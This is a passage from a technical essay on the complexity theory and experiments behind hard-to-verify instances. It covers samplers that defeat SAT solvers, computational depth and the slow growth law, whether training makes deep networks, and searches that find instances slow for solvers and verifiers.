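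To output formulas of one exact length, the sampler runs the procedure for two different lengths. It then picks at random from up to six of these formulas, so a deterministic solver errs at least 1/6 of the time. For randomized solvers, Gutfreund and colleagues state a lower bound of 3%, but they don't try to find the best constant.

Vereshchagin points out that their method really gives almost 1/6 for randomized solvers if the lengths may vary, because the solver's majority answer is wrong on one of three formulas and the solver gives its majority answer at least half the time. He raises the bound to 1/3 − ε, for any ε above 0, with a sampler that first runs the solver many times on each formula. If the majority answer on one of them comes up less than two thirds of the time, the sampler outputs that formula, since the solver will be wrong on it about a third of the time or more whichever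 answer is correct. Otherwise the sampler is more likely to output the formulas on which the solver is less consistent, which keeps the error rate at about a third or more whichever formula the majority answer is wrong on. Guessing at random gives an error rate of 1/2, and Vereshchagin leaves open whether the bound can reach it.

### Which artifacts the verifier fails on

In verification, a satisfying assignment corresponds to an input that violates the property. A satisfiable formula that S fails to solve is therefore like a flawed artifact whose flaw the verifier can't find. When the original procedure outputs Φ because S returned "don't know", the producer has no satisfying assignment and so can't prove that S failed.

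Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009), in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, close this gap with a procedure that outputs the missed formula and a satisfying assignment. They change Φ so that after S fails at one length, the formulas for greater lengths stay satisfiable until S finds a witness or the formulas are long enough for the producer to construct one from the shorter cases. They suggest that such certified failures may interest people who use SAT solvers in software verification.

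If P and NP differ, the theorem also implies that an efficient source can produce artifacts that have the property but that a sound verifier with a polynomial time limit can't certify in time. To see this, treat every "unknown" from the verifier as the answer "a violation exists". The resulting yes-or-no algorithm errs only on such artifacts. By the theorem, some efficient source makes it err at least 1/6 of the time, at infinitely many lengths.

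Gutfreund and colleagues note that an efficient translation from SAT to another NP-complete problem turns hard SAT instances into hard instances of that problem. A producer could use Sälzer and Lange's translation to turn the formulas into ReLU networks that a chosen verifier can't handle. These networks would encode statements about the verifier's own code, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce similar networks.

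### How much longer the producer works

If the solver takes n^a steps on formulas of length n, the sampler of Gutfreund and colleagues takes about n^(d·a²), where d is a constant. The exponent contains a² because Φ describes a whole run of the solver, so its length is a power of n^a, and the sampler then runs the solver on Φ. If a is 2 and n is 1,000, the solver takes a million steps, and the sampler would take a trillion even if d were only 1.

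This comparison applies when the output is a short formula of length n. When the output is Φ, the producer in the simple procedure works only a little longer than the solver, because Φ is longer and the solver gets more time on longer formulas. In both cases the producer must be able to run the solver. Gutfreund and colleagues consider this a fundamental difference from the hardness that cryptography needs, where the attacker can have more time than the person who made the problem.

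This difference also makes the theorem compatible with Heuristica. A solver with a higher time limit may handle every formula from a given sampler. A slower sampler then produces formulas that the new solver can't handle, a still slower solver handles those, and so on. Similarly, Grouse needs a week to find a problem that will occupy Gauss for more than a day.

The theorem has other limits. Each sampler is built around one solver, and a different solver may solve its formulas easily. The failures occur within a time limit, so a complete solver that kept running would eventually answer correctly. The result is also asymptotic, guaranteeing failures at infinitely many lengths that could be very far apart. Vereshchagin shows that the sampler works for every n under the stronger assumption that every solver fails at fairly regular intervals.

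The formula would also be impractically large. The standard translation makes Φ at least as long as the computation it describes, so a solver that runs for a billion steps would lead to a formula with billions of symbols. The million-variable formulas that Malik and Zhang described are much smaller. Although the theorem rules out a universal solver, it doesn't provide a practical way to attack one.

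### Replacing knowledge of the solver with more computing

A producer with enough time can generate hard instances without knowing which solver the verifier will use. For any polynomial time limit, Bogdanov and colleagues construct a single sampler that works against every search algorithm within that limit. At infinitely many instance lengths, each such algorithm has a probability above 2/3 of missing the satisfying assignment. The sampler runs in polynomial time, but takes longer than the algorithms it defeats.

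Gutfreund and colleagues go further with a single source that is hard for all polynomial-time algorithms. The source runs in slightly more than polynomial time, for example n^(log n). It picks a program at random from the beginning of a standard list of all programs, runs it, and outputs the result. As n grows, it picks from a longer stretch of the list, which eventually includes the sampler built for any given solver.

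A source built without knowledge of the solver causes a much lower error rate. If the right sampler is a program 1,000 bits long, it comes roughly 2^1000 places down the list, so the source would almost never pick it. The guaranteed error rate also falls slowly towards zero as n grows. Atserias reduced the knowledge needed in a different way. In his version of the theorem, for solvers that are small circuits, the producer only has to query the solver and never sees how it works.

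### Hard problems on random inputs

All these sources are contrived, but hard instances don't always need a contrived source. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if some NP problem is hard on average for some samplable distribution, then some NP problem is hard on average for uniformly random inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe one such problem, called bounded halting. Given a program, an input and a time limit, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of guesses makes the program accept the input within the limit.

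One proof by Impagliazzo and Levin gives each instance a random encoding. The encoding looks almost uniformly random and nearly always identifies the instance, but it doesn't reveal how the sampler made it. This matters because the sampler's random bits may give the answer away. If the sampler picks x and outputs f(x) for a one-way function f, anyone who sees its random bits also sees x. So although those bits are uniformly random, it isn't enough to replace each instance with them and ask whether the instance they produce has the answer "yes".

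The theorem replaces a contrived source of inputs with a contrived problem. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that a hard source for one NP problem also yields a hard source for every NP-hard problem, "albeit a very unnatural one". The inputs can instead be uniform, but then the known hard problems are artificial. The theory adds little when the problem and the source are both natural, as they are in verifying ordinary trained networks.

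### Instances that come with their answers

Some ways of producing instances make them easier to solve. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, study efficient samplers that output each instance with its correct answer. The sampler's random bits are a short certificate for the answer, because anyone can rerun the sampler with the same bits and get the same instance and answer. Deciding such instances is therefore in both NP and coNP, so it can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

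This partly supports the view that producers should supply proofs. If a producer's method guarantees that every artifact it makes has the property, the random bits it used can serve as the proof. But problems in both NP and coNP may still be hard for someone who doesn't have the bits. Some cryptosystems rely on lattice problems of this kind.

Yehuda and colleagues also trained neural networks to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another, which is an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of examples with a theorem prover and rewrote each one in ways that preserved its answer. The networks reached 94.2% accuracy on new examples made in the same way. Accuracy fell on the complete set of 537,477,120 small query pairs, and was lower still on larger pairs drawn without the rewriting. The 94.2% figure was therefore a large overestimate of how well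 the networks solved the general problem.

The same paper makes a much stronger claim, that for some NP-hard language, every efficient sampler produces only trivial instances, meaning that the first bit of an instance reveals its answer with high probability. If this were true, a polynomial-time producer could not generate hard instances of that language. However, the paper does not prove that the language is NP-hard, and the claim conflicts with the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues. If SAT translated efficiently into the language, translating a formula and reading the first bit would be a fast algorithm for SAT. The theorem would then give an efficient source of formulas on which this algorithm errs at least 1/6 of the time, and translating those formulas would give an efficient source of non-trivial instances. The safer conclusion from Yehuda and colleagues is the limit on samplers that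 also output the answers.

### Aim and effort

A producer can reach a hard instance through *aim* or *effort*. Aim means choosing a construction because it is hard, or searching for a particular solver's failures. Effort means computing time relative to what the solver has. Fravel and colleagues' search for slow instances had aim, because its score was the solver's running time. Training a network for accuracy takes a great deal of effort but has no such aim.

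If cryptography is possible, someone who deliberately builds an artifact around a one-way function can defeat verifiers that have vastly more computing time. Producing a hard instance therefore depends more on intent than on effort. Effort alone doesn't guarantee one, and the theorems don't settle whether a search for accuracy or small size would ever find such a construction.

In Heuristica, producing a hard instance takes computing time, whatever the producer intends. A malicious producer with little computing time would usually fail to make an artifact that stalls a well-chosen verifier. A long search might produce one without any intent to cause trouble, as Impagliazzo's example of the smallest circuits suggests. Verifiers would then need more computing time as training runs grow, possibly by a factor that is a large power of the increase.

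## Whether a simple artifact is an easy one to check

Simplicity bias makes searches favour artifacts with short descriptions, but a short description does not guarantee that an artifact is easy to check. Complexity theory shows that even the hardest instance of a given size has a short description, because the phrase "the first 1,000-bit instance on which this verifier is slowest" identifies it completely. Producing the instance from that phrase could take extremely long, however, so a search with limited time may never reach it. To judge whether simplicity helps verification, we therefore need to know how long it takes to produce the artifact from its short description.

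### Short descriptions and fast ones

Suppose a string x of n bits encodes an instance. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program runs. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. The time-bounded version, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where t is a chosen limit such as n³. A time limit can only rule programs out, so K^t(x) is never smaller than K(x).

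Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, study the difference between the two:

depth(x) = K^t(x) − K(x)

A string is deep if it has a short program but all its short programs are slow. Depth is relative to a time limit, since a short program may be able to produce a string in a trillion steps even if none can produce it in a million.

K also gives a natural way to weight strings by simplicity. If no program is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1 over all strings, by Kraft's inequality. They can therefore serve as probabilities, which theorists call the *universal distribution*. A string whose shortest program is 10 bits shorter than another's gets about a thousand times the probability.

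### When simple inputs are more likely

In *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, Li and Vitanyi (1992) proved that if inputs come from the universal distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case time.

Their example is Quicksort, which sorts a list of n items in about n log n steps on average when the list is in random order, but takes about n² steps in the worst case. For 1,000 items, that is roughly 10,000 steps versus a million. The slow cases include lists that are already sorted or nearly so. These lists are simple, so the universal distribution gives them high probability, which raises the average number of steps to the order of n².

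The general proof uses a source that, for each input length n, gives all the probability to the first input with the longest running time. A short program describes this source. Levin showed that the universal distribution gives each input at least 1/c of the probability that the source gives it, where c depends on the source but not on n. The average time is therefore at least 1/c of the worst-case time. However, c grows exponentially with the length of the program. If the program took 1,000 bits, c would be around 10^301, and the theorem would be of little practical use for inputs of realistic size.

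Bogdanov and Trevisan present a version of the argument that applies to wrong answers. Suppose a fast algorithm for a decidable problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n from the universal distribution. If it erred on any input of length n, the first such input would have complexity at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, or about 17 bits plus the constant for n = 1,000. A string of n zeros has a bound of the same form. Once n is large, the distribution gives such a simple string a probability above 1/n³, so the algorithm can err on only finitely many inputs.

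A preference for simple instances does not by itself protect against worst-case running time. Under the universal distribution, which favors simple inputs, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem runs in polynomial time on average unless P = NP. Li and Vitanyi suggest that worst-case time may matter in practice, because computable sources give their typical outputs roughly the same probability as the universal distribution does. But a particular source can still avoid the inputs that make an algorithm slow. For example, Quicksort is fast on randomly ordered lists, which come from a simple computable source.

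A stronger objection is that no real process draws from the universal distribution, since K doesn't include running time. Finding the slowest 1,000-bit instance by trying them all would take 2^1000, or about 10^301, runs of the verifier. That instance is likely under the universal distribution only because K leaves out the time needed to find it.

### Counting the time

Replacing K with K^t gives a distribution that an efficient sampler can imitate. The sampler picks a length n with probability proportional to 1/n² and a program length between 1 and n. It then generates a uniformly random program of that length, runs it for t(n) steps, and keeps any output of length n. It outputs each string x of length n with probability at least about 2^(−K^t(x))/n³.

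Antunes and colleagues prove that, for any time limit t, the following two statements about an algorithm are equivalent:

- Its running time is polynomial on average when each input x has weight 2^(−K^t(x)).
- Its running time on every input x is at most 2^O(depth(x) + log n).

The log n term allows polynomial time, since 2^(c log n) equals n^c, so inputs of depth zero must take at most polynomial time. Each additional bit of depth multiplies the permitted time by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, an input with 20 bits of depth may take about a million times longer than one of the same length with depth zero.

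One direction of the proof takes a single line. By Levin's definition, a running time T is polynomial on average if the weighted sum of T(x)^ε/n is finite for some ε above 0. Suppose that T(x) is exactly 2^depth(x), and take ε = 1. The sum over all inputs is then

Σ 2^(K^t(x) − K(x)) × 2^(−K^t(x)) / n = Σ 2^(−K(x)) / n ≤ 1.

The two K^t terms cancel, and Kraft's inequality gives the upper bound of 1. An input with 20 bits of depth may take a million times longer, but it is also a million times less likely under the time-limited distribution than under the universal distribution. Standard properties of Levin's definition extend the result to constant multiples of the depth and to extra powers of n.

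For the other direction, Antunes and colleagues group inputs of length n that have the same K^t and take about the same time. If a group has 2^r members, a program can list them and pick one by its position, so each member has a K of at most about r. A large group of slow inputs would make the sum too large unless each member had very little weight, and therefore a high K^t. So slow inputs must have a K^t well above their K, which means they are deep. As the time limit loosens, K^t approaches K and depth approaches zero, which recovers a polynomial-time version of Li and Vitanyi's theorem.

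The theorem concerns one particular source for each time limit, but later work extends it to every efficient source. *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2009) does this under a standard hardness assumption. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) describes a version that needs no assumption. This version replaces K^t with a measure in which the program may also read a random string, and a short program must exist for at least two thirds of the random strings. It follows that in Heuristica, where every efficient source is easy on average, there is a verifier for each polynomial time limit that is slow only on instances that are deep relative to that limit.

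### Three strings of 1,000 bits

| Instance | K | K^t | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random string | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Near 0 |
| A string of zeros | Very small | Nearly the same | Near 0 |
| The first instance on which a given verifier is slowest | About 17 bits plus the verifier's code | Possibly near 1,000 | Possibly near 1,000 |

A random string almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, and a program that contains the whole string can print it at once. A string of zeros has a short, fast program. Both strings are therefore shallow, although the first is as complex as a string can be and the second is extremely simple.

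The program for the slowest instance has to run the verifier on all 2^1000 candidates, unless someone finds a quicker way. If every program that prints the instance quickly is about as long as the instance itself, K^t is near 1,000. The depth is then also near 1,000, provided the verifier's code takes far fewer than 1,000 bits. Real verifiers take far more than 1,000 bits, but the same reasoning applies to any instance much longer than the verifier. A slowest input need not be deep, though. Quicksort's slowest inputs include sorted lists, which a short program can print quickly.

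Very deep strings exist. Antunes and colleagues show that at least 2^(εn) strings of length n have a depth of at least (1 − ε)n minus a multiple of log n, even with a time limit of 2^n steps. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this gives at least 10^30 strings with a depth of about 900, ignoring the logarithmic term. To construct them, one lists the 1,000-bit strings that no program of 998 bits or fewer can output within 2^1000 steps and takes the first 2^100. The list is long enough because it contains more than half of all 1,000-bit strings. Each chosen string can be identified by its position in the list, which takes 100 bits, so its K is about 100, while its K^t is at least 999. These strings make up about one in 10^271 of all 1,000-bit strings, so a random draw would practically never find one.

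### Deep instances can be easy

Depth makes it possible for an instance to be hard but doesn't guarantee it. For example, someone could encode a deep string in the clauses of a formula and add the two clauses "A" and "not A". The formula would be as deep as before, but any solver would refute it immediately. Similarly, a network could store a deep string in units whose output it multiplies by zero, so the string would have no effect on the network's output.

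Depth can even make checking easier. Charles Bennett, who introduced *logical depth*, an earlier form of the idea, points out in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that a table of answers to an NP-complete problem is deep, yet anyone who has it can look up those answers quickly. Similarly, in verification, attaching a proof that took a long search to find could make the instance deeper while reducing the recipient's work to a short check.

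### Shallow instances can be hard

Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if a computer given it as input runs for a long time and then halts. Such an object can be shallow, or even random, because creating it doesn't require running that long computation.

One-way functions, if they exist, provide shallow instances that are hard to verify. One example is the circuit described earlier, which tests whether a one-way function f gives the same output on the circuit's input as on the producer's secret x. A program containing x and the code for f can output this circuit quickly. If f preserves most of the information in x, no program that outputs the circuit can be much shorter, so the circuit is shallow. Finding a violating input still requires inverting f.

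This is consistent with the depth theorem, which guarantees fast answers on shallow instances only if the verifier is already fast on average over the time-limited distribution. If one-way functions exist, no verifier for such circuits meets that condition. So the theorem guarantees fast checking of simple, quickly produced artifacts in Heuristica, but not in a world with working cryptography.

Antunes and colleagues also apply a form of depth to the answer instead of the instance. They compare the length of the shortest fast program that outputs a satisfying assignment, given the formula, with that of the shortest fast program that only recognizes it. If the difference is small for a reasonable share of the satisfying assignments, a randomized algorithm can find one in quasi-polynomial time by running randomly chosen short programs on the formula. A verifier can find violating inputs of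 this kind the same way. The difference may be large for the circuit built from a one-way function. A program can easily recognize the violating input by running the circuit on it, but a fast program that produces the input may have to be almost as long as the input.

### Fast processes rarely create depth

An object has a Bennett logical depth of at least d steps, at a significance of s bits, if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2008) derives a quantitative relation between this measure and K^t − K.

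Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He calls this the *slow growth law*. By his definition, if x is shallow, some fast program p with almost no redundancy outputs it. If a short, fast process then turns x into y, p followed by the process is a fast program for y. If y were deep, this program could be shortened by many bits. Most of the saving would have to come from p, because the code for the process is short, but p has almost nothing to remove. If the process also tosses coins, the saving could come from an unusually regular run of tosses, but the chance of saving 20 bits that way is about one in a million.

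The law also applies to infinite sequences. *Relativized depth* (2021) calls a sequence deep if K^t − K grows without bound along it for every computable time limit t. If a procedure that is guaranteed to halt computes a deep sequence from a second sequence, the second sequence is also deep.

Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture by itself, but under the slow growth law this would almost never happen quickly. Adding a single bacterium makes the contents of the flask deep at once, because its DNA carries evidence of a long evolutionary history. The growth that follows adds little further depth. A fast process can therefore spread depth that is already in its input, though it can rarely create any.

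### Does training create deep networks?

Applying the slow growth law to training is an inference, since the law was not developed for machine learning. A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, which takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with N parameters then takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, or 1.2 × 10^20 for a billion parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the weights form a string of n = 16N bits, and training takes about n²/2 operations. Using 2,000 tokens per parameter would take a hundred times as many operations, but the number would still grow only as N². Training is therefore fast in the sense used in this theory, where any polynomial running time is fast.

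A theorem in Lu and Oliveira's survey makes the inference more precise. If a randomized program outputs x with probability δ in T steps, then x has a fast description of about log(1/δ) bits plus a multiple of log T, where the describing program may again read a random string. Li and Vitanyi's comparison of sources with the universal distribution shows that K(x) is usually not much below log(1/δ). The typical output of a short, fast program therefore has a depth of at most a multiple of log T. For the billion-parameter model, log T is about 67 bits, while the weights take 16 billion bits.

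This bound depends on the length of the training program, which here must include whatever generates the data. It applies well to a network trained on random arithmetic problems, since a short program can generate those quickly. It is much less informative for a network trained on human writing, which records the results of evolution, scholarship and long computations and so may already be deep. Training could then pass that depth on to the weights, much as the bacterium passes its depth on to the culture.

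Depth could also come from a search that runs for longer than any polynomial in the size of its result. For example, Impagliazzo's smallest circuits seem to take exponential time to find. If a function has a short description, its smallest circuit has one too, as "the first circuit of minimum size for this function". Such an exact optimum is simple in the same sense as the hardest instance, and it may be just as deep. Ordinary training stops far short of an exact optimum, so this possibility matters more for exhaustive searches.

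Even for shallow networks, the guarantee is weak in practice. In Heuristica, when depth is proportional to log T, a verifier can take as long as some fixed power of T, and T is already 10^20 in the example. Engineers also cannot confirm that a network is shallow by measuring its depth. Bennett explains that a deep object can be proved deep with exponential effort, but no one can prove that an object is shallow, because that would require ruling out a shorter program that runs for a very long time. Any argument that a network is shallow therefore has to rest on how its makers produced it.

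### From efficient sources to every instance

In Heuristica, only deep instances could be hard. It is still unknown whether Heuristica is possible, and recent work ties a version of it directly to time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask whether all problems in the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes built on NP, must be easy in the worst case if they are all easy on average for every efficient source.

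Hirahara had shown in 2021 that easiness on average would at least reduce the worst-case time to 2^O(n/log n). For n = 1,000, n/log n is about 100, so if the hidden constant were 1, this would mean 2^100 steps instead of 2^1000. Lu and Oliveira explain an idea behind the proof. If the time limit on programs rises in about log n stages, each limit a fixed power of the last, the shortest program for a string can lose only about n bits in total, so at some stage it loses at most about n/log n. With a 1,000-bit string and ten stages, at least one stage shortens the program by no more than 100 bits. Every string is therefore fairly shallow at some stage, and an algorithm can use that stage.

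Goldberg and colleagues show that the remaining question is equivalent to one about measuring descriptions. An algorithm receives a string, a length s and a time limit t. It has to distinguish strings that some program of s bits can output within t steps from strings that even slightly longer programs can't output with more time. The programs may use random bits and may ask for answers to problems in the hierarchy. The task has two versions:

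| Version | Extra time | Example with t = 10^12 and n = 1,000 | When the task is easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gap | A power of t | 10^24 steps | Exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average |
| Mild gap | t plus a power of n | 10^12 + 10^6 steps | Exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case |

The algorithm may give any output on strings that fall between the two cases. The mild gap leaves fewer such strings, so the problem with that gap is at least as hard. Being easy on average would imply being easy in the worst case if and only if a fast algorithm for the standard gap always led to one for the mild gap. The proof uses depth directly, since an algorithm for the standard gap can be used to solve an instance in roughly 2^depth steps. A typical random instance has a depth of only about log n, so this method is fast on average.

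Goldberg and colleagues closed the time gap when success on average is enough. For the worst case, they constructed an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step, with which the standard gap is easy but the mild gap is hard. Many proofs in complexity theory would still work if every program could consult the same oracle, and no proof of that kind can close the gap in the worst case. Ruling out Heuristica for NP would also settle the question for the hierarchy, so no proof of that kind can rule it out either. Until someone finds a proof that does, verifiers that succeed on average for every efficient source could still fail on deep instances.

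## What happens when search is aimed at a solver's running time

The theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues predicts that every fast SAT solver fails on some formulas, but those formulas are impractically large. Experiments can show whether an ordinary search finds hard formulas of practical size when it scores them by a solver's running time.

Fravel and colleagues ran such searches on four NP-hard problems. An off-the-shelf optimizer generates a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list into an instance of a fixed size. The optimizer then uses the solver's running time on that instance to choose its next lists. For SAT, the list has 3,000 whole numbers, which fill the three places in each of 1,000 clauses. The optimizer has no access to the solver's code, and the researchers deliberately used simple decoders with no built-in information about what makes an instance hard. They screened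 up to 256 optimizers on short runs, then gave the most promising ones up to 100,000 evaluations in each of five runs.

For comparison, the researchers drew at least as many random instances as one guided run had tried, and kept the slowest. The solvers for three of the four problems make random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. For these problems, the researchers also timed the guided search's best instance on new seeds.

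| Problem | Size | Slowest from guided search | The same instance on new seeds | Slowest random instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT | 200 variables, 1,000 clauses | 12.0 s | – | 0.47 s |
| Travelling salesperson | 20 cities | 13.5 s | 7.99 s | 0.85 s |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 20 points | 1.12 s | 0.48 s | 0.35 s |
| Flow shop | 10 jobs, 5 machines | 238.6 s | 235.3 s | 4.5 s |

The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a route along the lines of a graph can visit every point once and return to the start. In the flow-shop problem, every job passes through the machines in the same order, and the solver has to find the schedule that finishes earliest and prove that none is faster. The flow-shop result took only two runs of 50,000 evaluations each, and it beat 100,000 random instances.

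Each SAT formula's score was the running time of the fastest of three solvers, so a formula scored well only if all three were slow. The highest-scoring formula has no satisfying assignment, so the solvers had to prove that every assignment fails, as a verifier must when a property holds.

Picking the slowest of many independently drawn formulas would not have got this far. A typical formula takes about 0.01 seconds, and the slowest random formula with 1,000 clauses took 0.07 seconds. The 0.47-second formula came from a variant in which the number of clauses could change. A guided search, which adjusted its proposals step by step, found a formula about 1,000 times slower than a typical one. The comparison somewhat favours the guided search, because its result is the best of several runs and because slow instances use more computing time per evaluation. But a gap this large is good evidence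 that a step-by-step search can reach instances that random sampling would almost never include.

The gain for Hamiltonian cycle was much smaller, about threefold on the original seeds and less than twofold on new ones. Fravel and colleagues can't tell whether the small graphs, the decoder or the budget limited the gain. They also don't know whether the method stays practical for larger instances, since each evaluation takes longer as the search succeeds. The four studies together used about 184,000 hours of processor time, much of it to compare optimizers. Fravel and colleagues recommend a reduced procedure that would take a few hundred to a few thousand hours per problem.

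A search can also learn to produce many hard instances instead of a few. In *Learning to Sample Hard Instances for Graph Algorithms*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019) trained a neural network to generate graphs, using only the amount of computation an algorithm needed on each graph as the reward. In many settings, the graphs were a few to several orders of magnitude harder than random ones. They mention the practical danger that a user could make a scheduling program hang by submitting a malicious schedule.

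### Searches compared with experts

Fravel and colleagues also timed 498 formulas of similar size from the SAT competitions held between 2002 and 2025. The search's two best results were the formulas that took longest to solve, and 78% of the competition formulas were easier than the slightly weaker of these, which took 11.1 seconds. All the others came from seven families built by experts or special generators, whose formulas contain a hidden contradiction about counting, parity or equivalence. One further expert-designed formula, based on a theorem about colouring the numbers from 1 to 160, took every solver more than a minute. In the travelling-salesperson study, 23 of the 40 expert-designed instances also took more than a minute.

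A search with no knowledge of the problem can find formulas that are harder for solvers than most in a competition archive, and people who understand why solvers fail can design even harder ones. No competition formula from planning or other applications was nearly as hard as the ones the search found. This fits the suggestion Fortnow heard from SAT researchers that hard problems are the ones somebody designed to be hard, but the support is limited because formulas from real applications are often far larger than these.

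Combining a search with human expertise can work better than the search alone. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) looked for bad cases for heuristics, methods that usually work well but lack a strong guarantee. A small language model, such as GPT-4.1 nano, repeatedly rewrote short programs that output instances, and the system kept the programs whose instances scored best. The researchers then simplified the best programs by hand, tried to prove general results about them, and sometimes returned them to the model for another round.

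| Problem | What the score measures | Best known before | Model alone | With people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knapsack | Longest intermediate list relative to the final list | 2.0 | 646.92 | Grows faster than any fixed power of the number of items |
| Bin packing | Bins used relative to the fewest possible | 1.3 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Nested clustering | Cost relative to clusters that need not be nested | 1.0 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
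| Gasoline puzzle | Tank size relative to the smallest possible | 2.0 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

The bin-packing result is easy to check. Suppose each bin holds 42 units, and the items are six of size 7 and seven of size 6. The items total 84 units, so they fit in two bins only if both are exactly full. That requires all the 7s in one bin and all the 6s in the other, because no mix of the two sizes adds up to 42. The heuristic puts each arriving item into the fullest bin that has room. When the items arrive in random order, it usually mixes the sizes and needs a third bin. With larger numbers of the same pattern, it almost always does.

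Only the knapsack result concerns running time. The algorithm adds items one at a time and keeps a list of every selection that no other selection beats on both weight and profit. It would be efficient, relative to the length of its final list, if the intermediate lists were never much longer than that. Nikoleit and colleagues constructed instances with much longer intermediate lists. With 35 items, their formula gives an intermediate list of about 3.5 billion selections and a final list of about 9 million.

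A search that adjusted the numbers directly, without a language model, reached a ratio of only 1.93 on this problem. The better instances came from short programs that repeat a few kinds of item. These instances are simple and a computer can generate them quickly, so a bias towards simple artifacts would not have kept a search from finding them. The method also failed on several other problems, including a closely related form of clustering.

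### Hard cases for hardware verification

*EvolveGen* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims a search at hardware verifiers. It assembles a small program from arithmetic operations, loops and branches. A commercial compiler turns the program into two circuits, one with few optimizations and one optimized for speed, and a verifier has to prove that both compute the same result. Running the verifier to the end on every candidate would take too long, so the search scores each candidate by the verifier's predicted running time, based on the circuit and a brief run.

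Hu and colleagues ran the system for 24 hours against each of four verifiers. On three of them, the ten slowest cases all reached the one-hour limit, and on the fourth they averaged 58 minutes. The circuits averaged between about 4,000 and 20,000 gates and registers. One random generator produced circuits of about 720,000 gates and registers, but its ten slowest cases averaged at most 70 seconds on the three verifiers with reported results.

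In these cases the property holds if the compiler works correctly, so the verifiers ran out of time on circuits that satisfy it. They received only the two finished circuits. A compiler that recorded a proof of each change might have made the same pairs easy to check, as with the retimed circuits described earlier.

All these searches had unusual freedom. Fravel and colleagues' optimizer could change any entry in a formula, and the formula didn't have to be useful. Hu and colleagues' circuits had to come in equivalent pairs, but the programs behind them served only to slow a verifier. A trained network, by contrast, has to make good predictions. The experiments show that a modest search can reach rare, hard instances when it optimizes for slowness, which supports the third premise of the argument about optimization. They are not evidence that artifacts optimized for performance also tend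 to be hard to verify.

### Hard for which solver?

An instance that is slow for one solver may be fast for another. Fravel and colleagues tested this by running solvers that had not been used for scoring on the best instances the search found.

| Instance | Time on the solver that set the score | Time on another solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAT formula | 12.0 s (fastest of three) | 0.63 s |
| Flow shop, 6 jobs and 4 machines | 18.2 s | 0.33 s |
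| Flow shop, 8 jobs and 4 machines | 7.24 s | No proof within 60 s |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs and 5 machines | 238.6 s | No proof within 600 s |

The solver march, which finished the SAT formula in 0.63 seconds, works differently from the other three. Changing solvers also removed most of the difficulty in the smallest flow-shop case. The two larger flow-shop cases stayed hard. Without the second solver's times on ordinary instances of those sizes, it is unclear how much of that difficulty comes from the search.

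Changing only the solver's random seed can make an instance much easier. One travelling-salesperson instance took 9.97 seconds on the seeds used in the search but only 1.31 seconds on new ones, because the optimizer had partly fitted the instance to particular random choices. A verifier that restarts with new seeds would avoid this difficulty, but restarting would not help with the largest flow-shop instance, whose solving time barely changed on new seeds.

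How well hardness transfers between solvers also depends on how the researchers define the score. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write mixed-integer linear programs, the format into which Tjeng and colleagues translate ReLU networks. A solver for these problems first tightens the constraints and then splits what remains into cases. In one experiment, the score measured difficulty before the tightening step, and the model learned to write loose constraints that its training solver, HiGHS, handled badly. HiGHS solved at most 6% of the resulting problems without splitting, while another solver, SCIP, solved 33% to 57% of them without splitting.

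Singla and colleagues then trained a model with SCIP and measured the difficulty left after tightening. The median number of cases rose by a factor of 1.7 to 5 on two kinds of problem, facility location and dividing a graph into two parts. Apart from one tie, the trained model's problems also needed the most cases on two solvers not used in training. A third kind of problem, packing items into several knapsacks, stayed easy throughout. Once trained, the model generates hard problems without running a solver, so a producer would do most of the search only once.

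### Running several solvers at once

If different solvers fail on different instances, a verifier can run several, called a *portfolio*, and take the first answer. *Automatic Construction of Parallel Portfolios via Explicit Instance Grouping* (Liu, Tang and Yao, 2018) describes running complementary solvers together as a simple but effective strategy for hard problems. If four solvers each time out on one instance in ten, and their failures are independent, all four time out on only one in 10,000. If they all fail on the same instances, the portfolio times out as often as a single solver.

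Some results support the portfolio. Adding the solver march would have cut the time for the SAT formula from 12.0 seconds to 0.63. Two of the three original solvers took more than a minute on a classic formula that encodes the claim that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes, one to a hole, but the third detected the formula's symmetry and refuted it in 0.009 seconds.

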